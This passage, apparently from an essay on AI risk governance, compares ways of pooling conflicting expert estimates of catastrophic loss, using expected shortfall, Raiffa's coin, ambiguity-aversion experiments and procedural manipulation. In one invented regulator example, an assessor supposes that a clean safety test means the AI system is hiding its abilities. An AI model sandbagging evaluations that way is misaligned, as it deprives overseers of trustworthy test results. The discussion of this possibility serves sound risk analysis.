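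A numerical limit on risk is also incomplete without a rule for pooling estimates. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, says that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The frameworks cited in the paper are American dam safety guidelines, not limits that an AI regulator or developer has adopted. None of these studies identifies an AI developer or regulator that has said how it would pool conflicting estimates before comparing them with a limit.

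Whether a risk is judged tolerable could easily depend on whether forecasts are pooled by mean or median. Saeri and colleagues find five risks with a mean probability of catastrophe above 10% even if organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm at 12%; and inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power, at 11%. All five means narrowly fail a 10% tolerance, but the medians may all pass if these forecasts are as skewed as those for the scenario without new safeguards appear to be.

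## Arguments and experiments on which order to use

When the order can decide whether a system passes, the analyst should be able to defend the choice. Each order has an advantage that the other partly gives up. With aggregate-then-evaluate (ATE), all the reported figures describe one consistent set of probabilities, while evaluate-then-aggregate (ETA) bases every calculation on a distribution that some assessor actually holds.

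### The case for merging first

Figures produced by ETA can contradict each other. If the analyst averages A's and B's figures, VaR at 99.6% is $550 billion, which implies that the chance of losing more than $500 billion is above 0.4%. But the average of A's and B's estimates of that chance is 0.25%. No single distribution fits both figures, so anyone who uses the report has to choose which one to believe. ATE avoids this because every figure comes from the same representative distribution.

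Other people can also do more with a distribution than with a single risk figure. An insurer that already covers hurricanes can't add an ES of $300 billion for AI to its ES for storms, because the worst years for the two will rarely coincide. It has to simulate the two risks together. Under ETA, the insurer could run the simulation once with A's distribution and once with B's, then combine the results, but every later user would also need all the candidate distributions and a rule for combining the answers.

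Van Oosten and Wang want a theory that allows any attitude to risk, because most established models of ambiguity assume that people maximise expected utility when they know the odds. Finance, psychology and risk management often use other measures, including ES. Their definition of ETA also allows these measures, so flexibility alone doesn't favour ATE. Under ATE, an analyst who adds caution by shifting the representative distribution towards heavier losses can never lower its ES, whereas under ETA a cautious rule for combining separate ES figures can give a lower figure than neutral pooling does, as it did for A and C.

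Another argument for the linear pool applies if the analyst believes that A and B are equally likely to be right. The chance of a $1,000 billion loss is then half of B's 0.5%, or 0.25%, by the ordinary rule for multiplying probabilities. Decision theorists call this the reduction of compound lotteries, because it treats a lottery whose prizes are tickets in other lotteries as a single lottery.

This argument works only if the weights are the analyst's actual degrees of belief. If they come from diplomacy or headcount, as with the panel of eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts, the pool is a compromise with no special authority under the laws of probability. If the analyst thinks that A and B are both wrong, the weights on the two shouldn't add up to 100%.

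### The case for measuring first

Under ETA, the analyst never has to calculate with a distribution that nobody proposed, such as the first-order composite of A and B. ETA also keeps each assessor's answers together, whereas pooling a model's inputs separately loses the dependence between them. These advantages hold only over some kinds of ATE. For example, a linear pool of the assessors' complete distributions keeps the dependence and adds no new sizes of loss.

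ETA also makes disagreement easier to see, since the analyst has to write down $2 billion for A and $5 billion for B before averaging them. But the final $3.5 billion hides the disagreement as much as the pool does, because two assessors who both expected $3.5 billion would produce the same result. Publishing the separate figures shows the disagreement under either order.

A more basic argument for ETA is that, with any sensible combining rule, it preserves a ranking on which all assessors agree, whereas ATE can reverse it. Suppose a regulator must choose between releasing a system now and a slower release, and measures the risk of both by ES at 99%. For releasing now, the candidates are A's and C's distributions, each with an ES of $100 billion. Both assessors give the slower release a 2% chance of losing $120 billion, so its ES is $120 billion. Both therefore rank releasing now as safer.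 But pooling their distributions raises the ES of releasing now to $145 billion and leaves that of the slower release at $120 billion, so a regulator using ATE would choose the slower release.

The best reply is that A and C agree by accident. A rules out any loss above $100 billion, and C thinks a loss ten times as large is possible. A regulator who doesn't know which of them is right has reason to worry about both kinds of loss, even though neither assessor has reason to worry about both.

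ETA also requires the analyst to justify an aggregation rule. Probability theory gives a reason to average expected harms, weighted by credence, but no similar reason to average expected shortfalls or to take the worst one. An analyst who averages A's and B's ES to get $300 billion should be able to explain what that number measures. It is not the average loss in the worst 1% of cases according to A, B, or someone unsure which of them to believe.

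### Why there is no middle way

Li, Rohde and Wakker (2024) argue in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question* that a class of cautious methods that would keep the attractions of both orders is impossible. Their argument uses a theorem that goes back to André Nataf in 1948.

An option can be represented as a table with a column for each assessor who might be right and a row for each result of a chance event with known odds, such as a coin toss. Each cell gives the outcome for that combination. One plausible requirement is that improving any column, judged by itself, improves the whole table, which is the unanimity principle again. Another is that improving any row improves the whole table. Anyone who accepts both requirements, and whose preferences are consistent and free of sudden jumps, must value the table by giving each cell a separate value and adding these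 values up.

A sum is the same whether one adds by rows or by columns, so the order no longer matters. But a sum also can't reflect an aversion to ambiguity, because that aversion depends on how the cells combine. Anyone who wants to be cautious about conflicting estimates must therefore give up at least one of the two requirements.

Li and colleagues usually find the row requirement more convincing, and think that standard ambiguity models, which follow the columns, may have chosen the less plausible requirement. They reason that events that exclude each other can't physically interact, so what would have happened on tails shouldn't affect how one values heads. But "A is right" and "B is right" also exclude each other, so the argument for favouring rows needs the further claim that people have reason to care about the combination specifically when the odds are unknown.

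ETA satisfies the column requirement. Dealing with ambiguity separately in each row resembles ATE, but Van Oosten and Wang instead propose building one distribution for the whole table. A well-known argument about a coin shows that their method can break both requirements.

### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa published the argument in 1961, in reply to Ellsberg. Suppose one bag holds a red chip and a blue chip, and another holds two chips of unknown colours. Someone who dislikes ambiguity would rather bet on the first bag, whichever colour they have to bet on. Raiffa's advice is to toss a coin and bet on the unknown bag, choosing red for heads and blue for tails.

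| | Red chip drawn | Blue chip drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, so bet on red | Win | Lose |
| Tails, so bet on blue | Lose | Win |

If a coin flip decides which colour to bet on, the chance of winning is exactly 50% whatever colour is drawn, the same as for the known bag. On this view, paying extra for the known bag is a mistake, because the coin removes the ambiguity for free.

That conclusion comes from reading down the columns. The rows show that someone whose coin has landed heads now holds a bet on red from the unknown bag, which is the bet they disliked. The coin protects them only if they value the whole arrangement as though the chip were drawn first and the coin tossed afterwards.

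Raiffa's hedge works under the worst-case version of ETA because the chance of winning is 50% whatever the bag contains. It works for the same reason under ATE with the cautious capacity that gives each event its lowest possible probability. Yet that capacity gives each row, taken alone, a zero chance of winning. Replacing both rows with a known 40% chance of winning would therefore improve each row but make the whole arrangement worse, so this form of ATE breaks the row requirement. It also breaks the column requirement, because A and B both expect less harm from their disputed risk than from a known risk with an expected harm of $6 billion, but the composite puts the disputed risk at $6.5 billion.

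Raiffa's argument has limited force for decisions about AI. The coin works because a bet on blue wins exactly when a bet on red loses. A regulator deciding whether to release a system rarely has an opposite bet available, and a catastrophe harms people whichever assessor predicted it.

In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) tested whether 434 paid subjects hedge in this way. In the control group, subjects chose a colour and then a bag. A correct bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown one, so choosing the known bag meant giving up 20 cents to avoid ambiguity. About half chose the known bag.

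The other four groups made a choice for each colour, some of them at several prices, and a die determined which choice would count. For anyone in these groups who always bet on the unknown bag, the die worked like Raiffa's coin. The share of subjects whose choices showed strict ambiguity aversion fell to between 25% and 29%. So about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects seem to have treated their choices as one combined bet, while the others treated each choice separately.

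Rolling the die before or after the draw made no difference, although the row-by-row objection suggests it should. In a follow-up, the experimenters filled the unknown bag only after subjects had decided, so nobody could hedge by picking a colour at random in their head. Behaviour in the control group didn't change, which suggests people hadn't been hedging this way.

### A plan that a test reverses

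Critics also object that cautious people will make plans and then abandon them, or turn down free information. An invented example shows how.

A regulator is deciding whether to release an AI system that would bring $30 billion in benefits but might cause a $1,000 billion catastrophe. Two assessors both put the chance of catastrophe at 2%. A safety test is available, and both think it has a 50% chance of finding problems, but they disagree about what the result would mean. The trusting assessor thinks a clean result shows the system is safe. The suspicious assessor thinks a clean result means the system is hiding its abilities, and that developers will fix any problem the system shows openly.

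| Chance of catastrophe | Before the test | After a clean result | After a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting assessor | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| Suspicious assessor | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| Worse of the two | 2% | 4% | 4% |

A regulator who takes the worst case under ETA starts with an expected harm of $20 billion, which is less than the benefit, and plans to release. After the test, the worst case is $40 billion whether the result is clean or reveals a problem, so the regulator cancels either way. A regulator who foresaw this would pay up to $10 billion, the net value of the planned release, to avoid a free test.

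The caution causes this problem, and the order has little to do with it. Aggregate-then-evaluate with the cautious capacity has the same problem, because the chance it assigns to no catastrophe falls from 98% to 96% after either result. With equal credences, the linear pool keeps the chance of catastrophe at 2% throughout. Both assessors thought each result equally likely, so neither result changes their weights, and the regulator goes ahead with the release as planned.

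Defenders of caution have several answers. One is that the regulator could commit in advance to a plan that covers every test result, judge that plan as a whole, and stick to it. This avoids the reversal, but the regulator must then release the system while one assessor puts the risk at 4%. Another is that the regulator could predict the change of mind and take it into account, which is consistent but may mean refusing the test.

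Another answer is to add to the set of candidates a view on which the risk is 4% after either result. The worst case is then $40 billion from the start, so the regulator never plans to release and has no such plan to reverse. But neither assessor holds that view, which combines the trusting assessor's reading of a problem with the suspicious assessor's reading of a clean result. ETA then relies on an invented composite, which its supporters object to in some forms of ATE.

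Some defenders deny that the reversal is irrational. The assessors agreed about the risk before the test and disagree after it, so someone who cares about disagreement has learned something relevant. This answer is easier to accept for an individual than for a regulator, who would have to explain to the public why a free safety test was unwelcome.

### Whether disagreement should raise the assessed risk

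Suppose one panel gives two estimates of expected harm, $2 billion and $5 billion, and another gives two estimates of $3.5 billion. An analyst who averages the estimates gets $3.5 billion for both panels, while one who uses the worst case gets $5 billion for the divided panel, $1.5 billion more than for the other.

There is a good reason to worry more about the divided panel. When competent people have read the same research and still disagree by a factor of ten about the size of a catastrophe, the research evidently doesn't settle the question, and losses that none of them described become more credible. But an analyst can account for this directly by adding a candidate distribution with heavier losses and stating its weight, so that readers can dispute the assumption.

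Automatically increasing a risk estimate when assessors disagree can make a system look more dangerous after an optimist joins the panel. Suppose the reported figure is the average expected harm plus one standard deviation across the panel. If two assessors both estimate $5 billion, the reported figure is $5 billion. If a third joins and estimates no harm at all, the average falls to $3.3 billion, but the standard deviation rises from zero to $2.4 billion, so the reported figure rises to $5.7 billion.

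Raising the estimated harm of only one option because assessors disagree about it also biases the comparison. Assessors may disagree just as much about the harm of delaying a system, such as medical treatments arriving later. A regulator who assumes the worst case for the harm of release should have a reason for not doing the same for the harm of delay.

People don't always treat disagreement as a reason for alarm. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012) compared two kinds of uncertain advice in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*. In their first experiment, 61 engineering students in Paris considered a hypothetical loss of €1,000 on which two experts had given advice. In one version both experts put the chance at exactly 10%. In another, both gave a range from 0% to 20%. In the third, one expert confidently said 0% and the other confidently said 20%. The researchers found the sure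 loss that each student considered equally bad:

| Experts' advice | Average equivalent sure loss |
|---|---|
| One says 0%, the other says 20% | €102 |
| Both say 10% | €146 |
| Both say between 0% and 20% | €221 |

People judged the risk to be higher when the experts gave the same vague estimate than when they openly disagreed, although the midpoint was 10% in both cases. The researchers suggest that people give extra weight to advisers who sound certain, so the expert who said 0% pulled the judgement down. As this explanation predicts, when the midpoint was 90% and the confident expert said 100%, people judged the risk to be higher with conflicting advice than with vague advice.

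A second experiment with 63 students in Rotterdam again found that people overweighted a vague 10% chance, treating it like a known chance of about 16%. Their response to conflicting advice at 10% no longer differed from their response to a known 10% chance. The effect of vagueness is therefore better supported than the reassuring effect of conflict. Both experiments used imaginary losses, and €1,000 is far smaller than the losses in a catastrophe.

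### Whether dislike of ambiguity is a mistake

If people dislike ambiguity only because they can't multiply probabilities, there is little reason to build that dislike into a public estimate of risk. *Ellsberg Revisited* (Halevy, 2007) looked for a connection between disliking ambiguity and being unable to multiply probabilities. Subjects bet on the colour of a ball drawn from each of four urns and stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Each urn held ten balls, red or black. In the main experiment, 104 subjects could win 2 Canadian dollars per urn, and in a second experiment, 38 subjects could win 20.

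| Urn | Contents | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five red, five black | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| 2 | Unknown mix | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| 3 | Number of red balls drawn by lot from 0 to 10 | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| 4 | All red or all black, with equal chances | $0.95 | $7.74 |

In urns 1, 3 and 4 the chance of winning is 50%, so anyone who multiplies out the probabilities should give the three bets the same price. Only 23 of the 142 subjects did, and 22 of them also gave the ambiguous urn the same price as urn 1. Of the other 119 subjects, only 6 gave the ambiguous urn the same price as urn 1.

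Only one subject in the study priced the three known urns alike and the ambiguous urn lower. A standard worst-case model predicts this pattern, in which people calculate correctly with known odds and are cautious only about unknown ones. Some of the 22 may have been picking a round number, since 17 subjects priced every urn at exactly half the prize, but the association remained when Halevy excluded those 17.

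Most of the rest fell into two groups of 58. One group priced urns 1 and 4 about equally but urn 3 differently. The other group's prices tended to rise or fall steadily from urn 1 through urn 3 to urn 4. In both theories that fit these groups, people value each possible urn and then combine the values, as in ETA. This is weak evidence that people prefer ETA, because Halevy didn't test any ATE theory.

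Aydogan, Berger and colleagues (2018) separated the sources of uncertainty further in *Three Layers of Uncertainty*. They asked 125 students at Bocconi University in Milan to value bets of €20 on the colour of a card. In simplified form, the main versions were:

- **Compound risk:** the experimenter picks a deck from a pile in which half the decks are all red and half are all black.
- **Model uncertainty:** every deck is all red or all black, but nobody knows how many there are of each.
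- **Misspecification:** at least half of the decks are all red or all black, and the others, if there are any, could have any mix.
- **Ambiguity:** nothing is known about the decks.

Compound risk means knowing the chance that A is right, model uncertainty means not knowing that chance, and misspecification means that both A and B may be wrong. Students' attitudes to ambiguity were more closely related to their attitudes to model uncertainty than to their attitudes to compound risk. Misspecification fell between model uncertainty and full ambiguity, and added relatively little.

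The link between dislike of ambiguity and compound risk tended to disappear in simpler tasks and among students who were better with numbers, which counts against the idea that dislike of ambiguity comes only from bad arithmetic. Aydogan and colleagues also cite a 2015 experiment by Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido that used a design close to Halevy's but found a much weaker link.

The small effect of misspecification may not carry over to AI. A student facing an unexpected deck could lose at most a €20 prize, but if A and B are both wrong about AI, the loss could be larger than either of them imagined.

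### Forming a point estimate first

In *An experiment on outcome uncertainty*, Albarrán, Alonso and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a choice between the two orders. At the University of Alicante, 279 students valued lotteries with prizes of up to €15. One group knew all the prizes. A second knew only that the two middle prizes were random whole numbers of euros from a stated range, and a third wasn't told how the numbers were chosen.

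The researchers compared two ways of valuing an unknown prize. Suppose a ticket has a 50% chance of paying a prize that is equally likely to be €4 or €14, and a person values money by its square root. The researchers' "sophisticated" rule takes the square root of each possible prize and then averages the results, while their "naive" rule takes the square root of the best guess, €9. After applying the 50% chance of winning and converting back to euros, the ticket is worth about €2.06 under the sophisticated rule and €2.25 under the naive rule. The naive value is higher because it ignores the uncertainty about the prize.

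According to the paper's abstract, 40% of choices fit the naive rule better. But the estimate for all students is closer to 50%, and the 95% confidence intervals run from below 0% to above 100%, so the split is very uncertain. The naive rule is also cruder than ATE because it reduces an unknown prize to its average, whereas a representative distribution can keep all the possible values. It is most like averaging A's $100 billion and B's $1,000 billion into a single loss of $550 billion before doing anything else.

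All of these experiments describe how people choose, and most of the participants were students betting small sums. An institution can use a computer, take months to decide and record its reasons, and it acts for people who didn't choose its attitude to ambiguity. Even if every student in Alicante had merged the estimates first, a regulator would still need an argument for doing so. The experiments are more useful for predicting how officials and the public will misread a report, for example by giving too much weight to whoever sounds most certain.

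### Who chooses the procedure

A developer that wants to release a system has an interest in a low figure, and a rival or a campaigner may want a high one. With the same two estimates from A and B, the range for ES at 99% is wide:

| Procedure | ES at 99% |
|---|---|
| ETA, average | $300 billion |
| ATE, linear pool | $325 billion |
| Worst pool with 25% to 75% of the weight on A | $425 billion |
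| ETA, worst case | $500 billion |
| ATE, first-order composite | $550 billion |

If the limit were $400 billion, the system would pass under averaging and fail under the worst case, so the developer and an opponent could each cite respectable theory for the result they wanted.

Neither party would necessarily favour the same order every time. If the measure were VaR, a developer who had already seen A's and B's estimates would prefer the ETA average at the 99% level and the linear pool at 99.6%, because each gives the lower figure at that level.

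The same freedom exists when assessors give only yes-or-no judgements. Li and colleagues compare their result to a known paradox of majority voting. Suppose a system is unsafe only if it has a dangerous ability and its safeguards would also fail:

| Assessor | Dangerous ability? | Safeguards would fail? | Unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
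| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A chair who wants the system released asks for a vote on the last column, which passes two to one. A chair who wants to block the release instead asks for a separate vote on each question, then points out that the answers imply the system is unsafe.

The way information is presented can also lead people to use one order without being told to. Li and colleagues describe how the layout of a choice, the apparent timing of events and the withholding of some information encourage people to combine things in a particular sequence, and they warn that others can misuse these techniques. A committee would probably judge each estimate and then compare the judgements if its report had one page per assessor, but would settle on a probability for each size of loss if the report had one page per size.

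Assessors can also misreport their estimates to influence the result. Under a worst-case rule, a single assessor who wants a high figure can set it alone, while one who wants a low figure has no influence unless they already hold the highest estimate. An assessor can also gain influence by exaggerating a small risk upwards under the linear pool, or by claiming that the risk is practically zero under the geometric mean of odds. Baillon and colleagues (2012) suggest that advisers benefit from sounding confident even when no formula is involved, because people give extra weight to those who express certainty. They conclude that whoever pays for advice should make sure that advisers don't profit from pretending to be sure.

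The obvious protection is to fix the procedure before anyone sees the estimates. This includes the harm measure and its level, the order, the combining rule, the weights and the treatment of zeros, because leaving any of these open can change the verdict. The developer whose system is under review should not choose the procedure, and the body that does should apply the same one to every developer. Publishing the figure from the other order as well takes almost no extra work and shows readers how much the result depends on the order.

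Committing to a procedure in advance helps less if the people choosing it can already guess what the assessors will say. The views of well-known AI experts are often public, so a developer who knows that one likely panel member is far more worried than the rest can make a principled case for the median months ahead. A regulator can limit this by settling the procedure before recruiting the panel. The regulator also needs a fixed rule for who may join, because losing one assessor can change the verdict under any pooling rule.
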